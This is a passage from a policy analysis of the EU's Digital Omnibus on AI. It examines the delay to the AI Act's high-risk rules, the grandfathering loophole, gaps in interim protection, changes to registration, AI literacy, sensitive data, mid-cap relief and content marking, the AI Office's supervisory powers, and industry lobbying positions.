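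The Commission faced a legal obstacle that it did not mention in that answer. One of the grounds on which Article 41 allows common specifications is that the standards bodies have missed the deadline in the Commission's request. The Commission had moved that deadline to August 2026 by replacing its first request, so it could hardly rely on this ground any earlier. Its officials probably would not have been much faster than JTC 21 either, since they would have faced the same unsolved technical questions. But the Commission's stated reason was that it preferred standards, and the guidance it offered instead of common specifications gives companies no presumption of compliance.

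The Commission later missed its own deadline for the classification guidelines, so critics can also object that it used lateness as an argument when it was late itself. But those guidelines were not yet due when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The tools already overdue were the standards, which CEN and CENELEC write, and the national authorities, which governments appoint. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its officials attend JTC 21 only as observers and that it has no power to dictate the standards' technical content.

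That is a fair answer about the drafting, but not about the deadline, which the Commission chose. It also doesn't cover the guidelines, which were the Commission's job alone. Once the Commission missed the February date, its delay became part of the case for its own bill, and recital 40 lists guidance among the tools that were late. EDRi argues that the Commission should have responded to the delays with guidance and resources. That argument is most persuasive for the guidelines, because the Commission could have finished them without waiting for a standards body or a national government.

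### Will the tools exist by December 2027?

EN 18286 took just under a year to get from the start of its enquiry to the Official Journal. Two of the most important remaining drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity, entered their enquiries in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft's enquiry was planned for 27 August 2025, according to its catalogue entry, so it started more than eight months late. The table shows when the Commission would cite the cybersecurity draft if it took as long from the start of its enquiry as EN 18286 did.

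| Stage | EN 18286 (quality management) | Cybersecurity draft at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 (actual) |
| Enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | mid-January 2027 |
| Official Journal cites it | 14 October 2026 | late April 2027 |

On this estimate, companies would have the cybersecurity standard about seven months before the rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. Virkkunen had said a year was necessary, which would mean having the standards ready by 2 December 2026.

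The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Standards bodies can work faster than planned. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for EN 18286, shows that the approval stage closed on 11 June 2026, almost six months early. The delay may not slow them much, either. The ETUC, the trade union confederation that leads JTC 21's work on inclusiveness, said in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that it expected the omnibus to have no significant effect on the committee's work. But EN 18286 covers quality management systems, and a standard for those is probably easier to agree on than one for measuring bias. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard that it finds inadequate.

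Accuracy may be the hardest gap for the CV-sorting company to close. The Luxembourg data sheet lists a European draft on evaluating computer vision, which is of little use for reading CVs, and an international draft on evaluating language-processing systems. Both were unfinished in July 2026. An international standard also gives no presumption of conformity under the Act unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

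Some of the Commission's own documents are also due late. It has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring products after sale, which leaves Annex III providers three months to use them before their rules start. Its guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the Annex I rules start.

Recital 40 calls on the Commission to have the support in place in time, but recitals are not binding, and the rules now start on fixed dates whether or not that support is ready. The classification guidelines should be out long before December 2027, since the Commission had a full draft by June 2026. Most of the core standards will probably exist by then too, but if the remaining drafts slip by another eight months, as the cybersecurity draft already has, some requirements will begin to apply without a cited standard.

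## What protection is lost while the high-risk rules wait?

Until 2 December 2027, a company can sell CV-sorting software in the EU without breaking the AI Act, even if it hasn't checked the training data for bias. The requirement to check is still in the Act but does not apply until then. The law firm Kennedys described the Commission's proposal as a change to timing and procedure that left "the substantive obligations" alone. But EDRi, Amnesty International and seven other groups wrote in a joint paper in June 2026 that delaying safeguards "is not a neutral administrative choice".

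Kennedys was right about the text, but a later start still means less protection until the rules apply. Some of the systems that companies sell during the delay will never have to meet the high-risk requirements, even once the standards and authorities are in place. The rest of the loss is temporary and might be modest, since enforcement in August 2026 would have been weak anyway.

### What applicants and borrowers cannot rely on

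Suppose hiring software ranks a woman low because of a gap in her CV from when her children were small. Under the high-risk rules, the company that built the software would have to check for this kind of bias, and the software would have to keep records that might show what happened. The employer would have to have a competent person oversee the software and, under Article 26(11), tell applicants that it was using a high-risk system. The AI Act requires none of this during the 16-month delay, so she may never learn that software ranked her.

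Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an Annex III system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. Lawmakers did not postpone that article, but they postponed the rule that determines which systems are high-risk, so the right probably cannot apply to any system until December 2027.

Armangau quoted Peter Norwood of Finance Watch as saying that, under the Commission's plans, "a person could be denied a loan because of a biased AI model", or pay more for insurance because a model predicted poor health, "all without their knowledge or consent". Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance are both in Annex III. Once the rules apply, the provider of such a model must look for bias. The bank or insurer must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it, and must tell customers about its use.

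Norwood was right that the delay leaves borrowers with less protection against bias and secrecy. The high-risk rules require the provider to look for bias and take measures against it, though they don't guarantee an unbiased decision. The delay doesn't affect his point about consent, because the high-risk rules never required a bank to ask for it. Consent is a data protection issue, which the separate omnibus bill on data addresses.

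Patients lose less protection from the 12-month delay for Annex I systems. The maker of a surgical robot, for example, must still comply with medical device law, including its outside assessment. During the delay, patients lack the additional protection that the AI Act was to provide against risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness.

The two EU-level data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, accepted in January 2026 that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective", but worried about the effect on fundamental rights. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for certain duties, such as transparency, according to Pingen's summary for the legal website eucrim. If the transparency duties had applied from that date, the job applicant might at least have learned that software ranked her.

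### Systems that never have to comply

Laws often exempt products already on the market when new rules begin, which lawyers call grandfathering. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system is exempt from the high-risk rules if its provider placed it on the market, or an organisation put it into service, before those rules start. It loses the exemption if its design changes significantly after that, and the Act's bans apply to it throughout.

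The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. An employer who uses an exempt system therefore has no high-risk duties either. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model can qualify too, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use.

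The Act already included grandfathering, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026 in the original wording of *Article 111, EU AI Act*. The omnibus tied the cut-off to the start of the high-risk rules, so delaying the rules also delayed the cut-off. The table shows how this affects CV-sorting software first sold in March 2027.

| Event | Under the original dates | Under the new dates |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027: a private employer buys the first copy | The system must comply before the sale | No high-risk duties, then exempt from 2 December 2027 |
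| June 2028: another private employer buys the same version | The system must comply | Exempt |
| 2029: the provider changes the design significantly | The new design must comply | The new design must comply |
| The provider intends the system for public authorities | The system must comply before the first sale | The provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, also used hiring software as her example. She told Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that a system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely".

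The second row of the table depends on recital 39 of the amending law. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are exempt as well. A company could sell a single licence on 1 December 2027 and keep selling the same version for years. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also treats the first unit as decisive. Article 111(2) itself does not mention units or models, so without the recital a regulator might have argued that each copy is a separate system with its own date of sale.

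How long the exemption lasts in practice depends on what counts as a "significant" change. According to recital 177 of the original Act, the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. But an exempt system did not need this assessment, so a regulator may have nothing to compare the change with. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with AI agents, whose behaviour can drift during use in ways that are hard to classify as substantial modifications or not.

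Caroli is legally correct that the exemption lasts "indefinitely", but many systems will probably lose it. AI products become outdated quickly, and a provider that replaces the model inside its CV-sorting software may well have changed the design significantly. But the exemption gives the provider a reason to delay such changes, including a redesign that would make the software less biased.

Applicants for public jobs are better off in the long run, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Soares wrongly gives the date as 31 December 2030. The original Act had the same deadline, but only systems from before August 2026 could wait until then. Software that a town hall buys in March 2027 can now go almost three and a half years without meeting the high-risk duties, whereas under the original Act it would have had to meet them from the start.

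It is less clear how the 2030 deadline applies when a provider sells the same product to public and private buyers. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If regulators take the same approach to the deadline, a company that never mentions public authorities in those documents could argue that the deadline does not cover a copy that a ministry buys.

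The omnibus delayed the rules for Annex I systems by one year but appears to have given manufacturers two more years to qualify for the exemption. The original cut-off for the exemption, 2 August 2026, applied to all high-risk systems, although the rules for Annex I systems were not due to start until a year later. Read literally, the original Act therefore required a surgical robot first sold in early 2027 to comply from August 2027. The new cut-off for Annex I systems appears to be 2 August 2028, the day their rules start.

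This also shows that lawmakers could have postponed the rules and left the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The CV-sorting software from March 2027 would then have had until December 2027 to comply, by which time most of the standards should exist. The missing standards are a good reason to give its provider more time, but not to exempt the software permanently. Rebuilding a product that customers already use is expensive, as a defender of the law could point out, but lawmakers accepted that expense for systems intended for public authorities.

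### Will companies rush systems to market?

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" in an interview with Soares. He said the timetable creates "an incentive to put things on the market" early, especially riskier systems, because those have the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, told Soares that some companies might push risky systems onto the market to avoid the cost of complying.

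Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) calls the delay "especially concerning" because of the exemption, and the joint paper Amnesty signed in June makes the argument about incentives explicitly. The strongest claim is in *AI Omnibus* (2026) by ECNL, a group that works on civil society law and also signed the joint paper. It says providers of non-compliant systems are "likely" to rush them to market. Both *AI Omnibus* and the joint paper give the delay as 15 months, but it is 16.

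These are predictions, and neither Soares nor ECNL names a company that has brought a launch forward. The original Act already gave companies an incentive to sell a system before the cut-off. The omnibus gave them another 16 months to do so and confirmed that one early sale is enough. Some companies may still prefer to comply because they expect to redesign their product soon or because customers ask them to. The incentive is probably greatest for a company with a finished product that it does not plan to change much.

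Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who led the bill for the internal market committee, defended the delay, saying that the deal would make the rules "more workable in practice" and "pause the high-risk requirements", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* (2026). "Pause" is accurate for systems that reach the market after December 2027, but the requirements may never apply to the exempt ones. Recital 39 of the amending law similarly justifies a "grace period" by the need to give providers "sufficient time", but for private users this period has no end date.

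### What protects people in the meantime

The Act's bans already apply. For example, an employer may not use AI to read applicants' emotions in a video interview, except for medical or safety reasons. But ordinary software that ranks CVs or scores borrowers is legal, so the bans do not help the people in the examples above.

Most of the Act's transparency duties also kept their original date of August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the extra time for marking AI-generated content does not extend to systems that interact directly with people. So an applicant whose first interview is with a chatbot must be able to tell that it is a machine. This duty does not apply if the software only reads her CV, because she never interacts with it.

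The rules on general-purpose models have applied to their developers since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. But as Nannini and colleagues explain, a system built on another company's model is regulated separately from the model. The model's developer has duties concerning the model itself, but does not have to check whether a hiring tool that someone else builds on it treats women fairly. Many credit-scoring systems do not use a general-purpose model at all.

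Data protection law gives individuals more direct help. The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force, and its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In most cases where the GDPR allows such decisions, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that CV screening can trigger.

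Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have also given borrowers some of the protection that the AI Act would provide. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the court held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case of 2025, which involved a customer refused a phone contract, it held that people can demand an explanation of how such an assessment used their data.

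The GDPR still leaves gaps. If a recruiter looks at the software's ranking of candidates but makes a real decision herself, Article 22 may not apply, even though the ranking influenced her. The high-risk rules cover software that only assists a decision. They also require the provider to test the software before selling it, whereas a right to contest a decision helps only after the harm is done, and only if the person suspects something went wrong.

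The GDPR requires organisations to assess risky data processing in advance. But EDRi and others argue in their joint paper that in practice most organisations focus these assessments on data security. They add that a system can harm people through its design or through non-personal data. ECNL points out that organisations do not publish the assessments. It also warns that the omnibus bill on data, still under negotiation in May 2026, could weaken the GDPR's protection by narrowing the definition of personal data.

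Equality law applies whether or not an employer uses AI. EU law bans discrimination at work on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, age and disability. For services such as loans, the EU-wide bans cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin, though many countries go further. If the woman with the gap in her CV can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

Those facts are hard for her to find. In the Meister case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or on what criteria, though a court may take the employer's silence into account. The high-risk rules would have produced documentation and records that regulators and equality bodies could examine. The amended Act already allows companies to process sensitive data to test their systems for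 bias, but their duty to look for bias starts only when the high-risk rules apply.

A rejected applicant or borrower has legal rights during the delay, but they mostly take effect after a decision, and she has to discover and prove the problem herself. The high-risk rules were meant to make companies look for problems beforehand, although they might have achieved less than their supporters hoped even if they had applied on schedule. *The European Union's AI Act*, an academic book chapter, criticises the Act for leaving key regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective means of redress.

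### Evidence of harm and the number of systems

There is evidence that systems of this kind can cause harm. Amnesty International reports that fraud-detection algorithms in the welfare systems of Denmark, France, Sweden and the Netherlands have disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, migrants, refugees and people on low incomes. These cases show why lawmakers wanted rules, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the delay, because the original Act already gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems in use before August 2026 into compliance. The delay affects new systems that authorities introduce before December 2027.

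Norwood's refused borrower was hypothetical. He, Amnesty and ECNL made their arguments before 2 August 2026, so none could have documented harm from the delay. Such harm would also be hard to detect, because the postponed duties include keeping records and informing applicants.

The number of affected systems is also uncertain. Virkkunen wrote in her answer to a parliamentary question from 2024 that the Act's requirements fall mostly on "a small number of AI systems". The Commission's 2021 impact assessment assumed that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Neither description indicates how many systems will reach the market between August 2026 and December 2027, the number that matters for grandfathering. The EU database of high-risk systems could have provided a count, but companies don't have to register a system as high-risk until the classification rule applies.

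## Which other changes reduced duties under the Act?

In its position paper on the AI omnibus, BEUC objected to the delay and to four other changes, which concerned public registration, AI literacy, sensitive data and relief for small mid-caps. Niestadt reports that BEUC thought the proposals went far beyond "targeted modification". Its case was strongest on registration and literacy, because there the Commission wanted to abolish a duty on companies. The Parliament and the Council restored both duties in a weaker form.

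The main expert assessment was Joint Opinion 1/2026, a non-binding opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). They adopted it on 20 January, about two months before the Parliament and the Council settled their positions. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

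In a press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported the bill's aim of solving practical problems with the Act, provided that simplification did not lower the protection of fundamental rights. They also backed an EU-level sandbox and, within limits, the wider use of sensitive data to find bias. They opposed the changes to registration and literacy. In their view, according to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026), the Act already had ways to balance innovation with people's rights, and loosely drafted amendments could upset that balance. On the delay, Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion* reports that they shared Caroli's concern about grandfathering.

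| Change | Commission's proposal | Adopted law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | No duty to register | Duty stays, with a shorter entry | Mostly reversed |
| AI literacy | Governments encourage companies to train staff | Companies must support staff literacy, but need not reach a set level | Softened |
| Test for using sensitive data against bias | "Necessary" | "Strictly necessary", as in the original Act | Reversed |
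| Who may use sensitive data against bias | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model | The same | Survived |
| Small mid-caps | Simplified documents and lower caps on fines | Both, but the lower caps do not cover breaches of the bans | Survived |
| Marking of output by existing generative systems | Six more months | Four more months | Softened |
| AI Office | Sole supervisor of some systems | The same, with exceptions and detailed powers | Survived |

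### Registration

When a provider judged its own Annex III system not to be high-risk, the Commission wanted to still require a written assessment but no longer require an entry in the public database. It called registration "a disproportionate compliance burden" for systems that posed no significant risk.

That argument assumes that the provider has judged its own system correctly, which an outsider might want to check. If the program that copies details from CVs into a table for a recruiter also leaves out applicants whose CVs have an unusual layout, it affects who gets considered for the job, and the exemption may not hold. A national regulator could ask the provider for its written assessment, but only if the regulator knew the program existed. A journalist or a trade union would have no right to see the assessment. Providers would also have had less reason to be careful about claiming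 the exemption, since few people could have noticed a false claim.

Civil society groups wrote to lawmakers in February 2026 asking them to reinstate registration. The data protection authorities, BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors also wanted to keep it. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, supported the Commission's change.

The European Economic and Social Committee's objection carries particular weight because the committee broadly supported the bill, including the link between the high-risk rules and the standards. Niestadt reports that the committee still did not want a provider's classification to remain purely internal. It called for a procedure for providers to register these systems or notify national authorities where necessary. Notification alone would have helped regulators find the systems, but it would not have helped journalists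 or applicants.

The committee adopted its opinion on 18 March, five days after the governments in the Council decided to keep registration. The Parliament took the same position. In the negotiators' side-by-side comparison of the texts, both mandates describe registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". So the two institutions agreed with the critics on the principle before negotiations between them began.

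The adopted law shortens the entry for these systems by deleting two of the nine items that Annex VIII of the Act required. It removes the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk and the list of member states where the system was available. The entry still identifies the provider, the system, its purpose and the legal condition the provider relies on.

A journalist will therefore be able to learn that a hiring program exists and that its provider considers its task "narrow", but not the provider's reasons. Regulators can still request the full assessment. Losing the list of countries matters less, although a regulator in Portugal, for example, will find it harder to identify the systems used there. For policing, migration and border control, the original Act already put the entries in a non-public section of the database.

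The recital on registration says that the shorter entry does not undermine protection. This slightly overstates the case, because the entry no longer includes the summary of grounds, the only part that explained the provider's reasoning. But the loss is much smaller than the one the Commission proposed. The registration duty probably has no practical effect before December 2027, because it depends on the postponed classification rule.

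### AI literacy

The Commission defended the delay by saying that the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect and that companies lacked the standards to follow them. It could not defend this change the same way, because the literacy duty had applied since February 2025.

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, though the Act did not define what level was sufficient. An employer with CV-sorting software had to make sure its recruiters understood the tool well enough for their work, for example that a high score is a prediction and can be wrong.

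The Commission proposed replacing companies' duty to train their staff with official encouragement, so a company that ignored the encouragement would not be breaking the law. It argued that a single duty for all companies was ineffective and burdened small ones most. It estimated that this change would save companies more than any other in the bill.

The data protection authorities, BEUC and the doctors' committee all wanted to keep companies' duty on AI literacy. The Council largely sided with the Commission. It kept the proposal to encourage literacy instead, and added that the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented, should recommend common objectives for it.

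The Council also pointed out that other articles of the Act would still require trained staff. Article 26(2), for example, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. This is a fair answer for high-risk systems in the long run, but the same bill postponed Article 26(2). Until December 2027, the literacy duty is the main provision of the Act that addresses whether a recruiter understands the software she uses.

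The Parliament insisted on keeping an AI literacy duty, though a softer one than the original. Its official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, describes a requirement to take steps to help improve staff literacy, with support from the Commission and governments. The final Article 4 combines the Parliament's duty with the Council's common objectives. Providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

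The new article adds that companies do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The original did not require a guarantee either, but it did require companies to do what they could to reach a sufficient level, and a regulator could judge their efforts against that goal. Under the new article, an employer that gives its recruiters one short online course has probably taken a measure to support their literacy, even if they learn little from it.

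The recital that explains the change no longer contains the Commission's claim that the old duty was ineffective. It still says that literacy should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", which is odd because the article it supports keeps the obligation.

### Sensitive data and strict necessity

The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The prohibition protects people against discrimination, but it also makes some discrimination harder to detect. To check whether its software ranks Roma applicants lower than others, the CV-sorting company may need data showing which applicants are Roma.

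Article 10(5) of the original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who could process sensitive data where "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias, under six conditions. For example, they could use sensitive data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They could not pass the sensitive data on, and they had to delete it once they had corrected the bias. The exception did not cover the employer who used the software, or the provider of a system that was not high-risk.

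The Commission proposed to open the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, and to lower the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

The difference between "necessary" and "strictly necessary" can affect how much personal data a company may collect. Suppose a company could test its hiring software for bias by using invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, asking a few hundred volunteers to state their ethnic origin, or recording the ethnic origin of every applicant for a year. The last method might give the most precise result, so the company could argue that it was "necessary" for a thorough test. Under strict necessity, the company must choose the least intrusive method that works and collect no more data than that method needs.

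The condition about synthetic and anonymised data partly overlaps with strict necessity, because both rule out sensitive data where other data would be enough. But strict necessity also limits how many people's data a company takes once it has shown that it needs some sensitive data, which the other condition does not do.

The data protection authorities accepted the wider exception. According to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, they asked lawmakers to restore the words "strictly necessary" and to explain the exception's scope in a recital. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted the exception to apply only where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. The doctors' committee also asked for strict necessity. BEUC objected to extending the exception to all AI systems, while CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, welcomed the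 exception.

The Parliament and the Council restored the strict necessity requirement, and the adopted law applies it, along with all six conditions, to everyone who uses the exception. One condition requires the organisation to record why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked, so a data protection authority that investigates later will have a written justification to examine.

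Lawmakers met the authorities' other request only in part. Organisations outside the original group of high-risk providers may use the exception only against biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but the article sets no threshold for how serious the effect must be. The Council had wanted a recital to say that the exception would probably apply less often to systems that are not high-risk, since they pose lower risks. The final recital leaves this out and gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias can keep some groups from getting public services.

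This change gives more organisations access to sensitive data, so people have somewhat less privacy than under the original Act. They may also get fairer systems, because an employer can now test how the CV-sorting software treats its own applicants, who may differ from the people in the provider's test data. The law does not require employers to do this, so the benefit depends on whether they choose to. Still, data protection authorities supported the extension in principle, so it is hard to call the change a plain loss of protection. Critics would have had a much better case if the law had adopted the lower legal test.

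### Relief for small mid-caps

A small mid-cap is a company with fewer than 750 employees and either no more than €150 million in annual turnover or no more than €129 million in assets. For a medium-sized enterprise, the limits are 250 employees and either €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. The original Act gave small and medium-sized enterprises some relief, but a growing company would have lost it as soon as it passed those limits. The Commission wanted to prevent this sudden increase in duties.

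BEUC was concerned about extending the relief, while the European Economic and Social Committee supported simpler documents and procedures for mid-caps. The Council kept the Commission's reasoning. The Parliament added that lawmakers should extend the relief only "where appropriate" and without endangering the Act's level of protection. The final recital includes this wording.

Most of the relief concerns paperwork. A mid-cap may use a simplified form for its technical documentation, and an outside assessor must accept the form. Its quality management system can be proportionate to its size, but it must still respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed for its AI system to comply. If the CV-sorting company has 600 employees, it must still check for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight, as a larger company would. This part of the change fits the Commission's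 definition of simplification well.

Unlike the other changes, the lower caps on fines do not save a compliant company any work. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the maximum is now the lower of the two. If the CV-sorting company has a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3 million.

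Mid-caps that breach the Act's bans, however, can still be fined up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the cap is the lower of the two amounts even for these breaches, so lawmakers treated mid-caps more strictly where the harm is likely to be greatest.

The number of companies that benefit is probably small, since 99.8% of EU companies are already small or medium-sized, according to the Parliament's text. But a relatively small company's software can affect many people. A hiring-software company with 600 employees, for example, could score millions of applicants. BEUC's concern is therefore most convincing on fines. A €3 million fine would hurt a company with a turnover of €100 million, but it might not outweigh the profit from a successful product that breaks the rules.

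The adopted law also makes one duty more specific, which may help smaller companies. If a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Breaching this duty can now lead to a fine under the Act. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many large developers will probably do so.

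### Marking AI-generated content

The Commission proposed to give existing generative systems six more months, until 2 February 2027, to start marking their output in a form that software can detect. CCIA Europe asked for another six months, which would have moved the deadline to August 2027. The Parliament wanted to allow only three months, until 2 November 2026.

The final law set the deadline at 2 December 2026. The recital says the four months were meant to let providers adapt "without disrupting the market". Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 got no extra time.

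This delay was much milder than the one for high-risk systems because it was shorter and had no permanent exemption. An image generator from 2023 therefore now has to mark its output just like a new one. But the images it produced without a mark during the four-month delay will stay unmarked, and people will keep sharing them.

Under the omnibus, the Commission can also no longer use a formal legal act to give a good code of practice on marking and labelling general validity across the EU. It now assesses whether following the code is enough to comply with the Act. If it finds the code inadequate, it can still set common rules itself.

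### The AI Office

The changes to supervision barely change companies' duties, but they affect how likely those duties are to be enforced. Under the original Act, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The Commission proposed to make the office the only supervisor of these systems, and to have it supervise AI in very large online platforms and search engines as well.

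The adopted law does both, and it also covers cases where one company developed the model and another in the same group developed the system. If a large model developer sells its own CV-sorting tool, the AI Office supervises the developer. If a separate company builds such a tool on the developer's model, its national authority still supervises it. National authorities also supervise employers that use either tool, unless the employer belongs to the same group as the provider.

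National authorities also remain responsible for systems built on general-purpose models in several sensitive areas. These include products covered by the laws in Annex I, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police forces, border authorities and, in certain cases, financial institutions.

There are good reasons to expect this change to strengthen enforcement. The AI Office already supervises the models, so its staff should understand the systems that developers build on them. A large developer will no longer deal with 27 authorities that might reach different conclusions, or benefit if its home country is slow to act. This is especially important because some governments were late in naming an authority.

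The office also gets powers to inspect a company's premises, seal its records, demand explanations of how a system works, and order the company to keep data. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. It can also fine a company for breaking any provision that applies to it, including provisions missing from the Act's general list of fines. Read literally, this includes the AI literacy duty, so a large model developer could be fined for neglecting staff training, while the general list provides no such fine for the CV-sorting company.

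The main argument against exclusive supervision is that if the AI Office does not act against a system, no national authority can step in under the AI Act. The Parliament had proposed a partial remedy for very large platforms and search engines, under which the authority in the provider's home country could act if the Commission had not opened a case. The final law drops this proposal but lets a national authority send the AI Office a reasoned request. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers or explain why not.

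The AI Office's independence is another concern, because the office belongs to the Commission, which also promotes the use of AI in Europe and negotiates with foreign governments that dislike the EU's digital rules. The Parliament's negotiating position would have added to this concern by asking the office to promote innovation and competitiveness, alongside fundamental rights, when it enforced the Act, but the final law does not contain that instruction. The law leaves the EU's own AI systems under the EDPS, which is independent of the Commission.

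Which side turns out to be right may depend on the AI Office's funding. Under the adopted law, the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so no posts are guaranteed. The office can also close a case by making a company's own commitments binding. This can fix a problem faster than a long dispute over a fine, but it can also let the company off lightly if the office is not demanding enough. On paper, the change strengthens enforcement against the largest companies. The AI Office can open an investigation after a complaint, but a rejected applicant may still find an office in Brussels harder to approach than a regulator in her own country.

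The new EU-level sandbox, which the AI Office may run for systems under its supervision, drew less concern. The data protection authorities supported it and asked for a role. The Parliament wanted to name the EDPB as a participant, but the law requires close cooperation with the "relevant competent authorities" without naming the EDPB.

In a related change, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now go through the market surveillance authority to get documents under the AI Act. An equality body that suspects the CV-sorting software of discrimination will have to wait while the regulator obtains the file from the company. Lawmakers did require the regulator to provide access without undue delay. The bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly from a company, so the change may hardly affect those with strong national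 powers. The others will depend on how quickly the regulator responds.

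## Why did industry say the delay was not enough?

Almost every business association that took a position on the AI omnibus wanted the high-risk rules postponed, and most wanted other changes too, though they did not agree on which. Makers of machines and medical devices asked lawmakers to stop applying the AI Act directly to their products. Internet companies wanted fixed dates and more time to mark AI-generated content, while associations of small companies wanted standards and guidance to come first. Lawmakers agreed to fixed dates and exempted machinery but not medical devices.

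### What the associations asked for

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for companies that make or rely on digital technology, called the delay urgent but insufficient. "Rushing may secure a delay – but it will freeze unresolved problems for years," its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said in *AI Act delay is not enough* (16 February 2026). She wanted the Commission to put the postponement into a separate bill so that lawmakers could pass it quickly and then take their time over the rest.

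DIGITALEUROPE's position paper of the same day argues that the approaching August deadline pushed lawmakers to accept a weak reform in order to save the delay. EU laws took about 20 months on average in the previous parliamentary term, and the AI Act took 39. The omnibus took eight. The EU also had a precedent for separating a delay from the rest of a reform. The Commission proposed a separate delay to the EU's sustainability reporting rules in February 2025, and the Parliament approved it on 3 April.

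CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, wanted a separate bill only if the talks dragged on. Its *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts fixed dates first and also asks for a 12-month grace period for marking AI-generated content, for new systems as well as existing ones. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice on marking were due only shortly before the marking duty began, so companies would have had little time to follow them.

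The telecommunications industry wanted the longest wait. Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) asked for the high-risk rules to start one year after the standards and guidelines were in place, because companies could not begin internal preparations until then. Virkkunen herself had spoken of a year. The two groups also wanted a common date of August 2028 for Annex III and Annex I systems, which would have given the CV-sorting company eight months beyond the Commission's final deadline.

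SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, took a position closer to the Commission's. Its president, Petri Salminen, welcomed a delay "until standards and guidance are ready" in EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). He also said small companies needed stable rules to plan and invest. Niestadt reports that SMEunited considered it necessary to tie the rules' starting dates to the standards and guidance.

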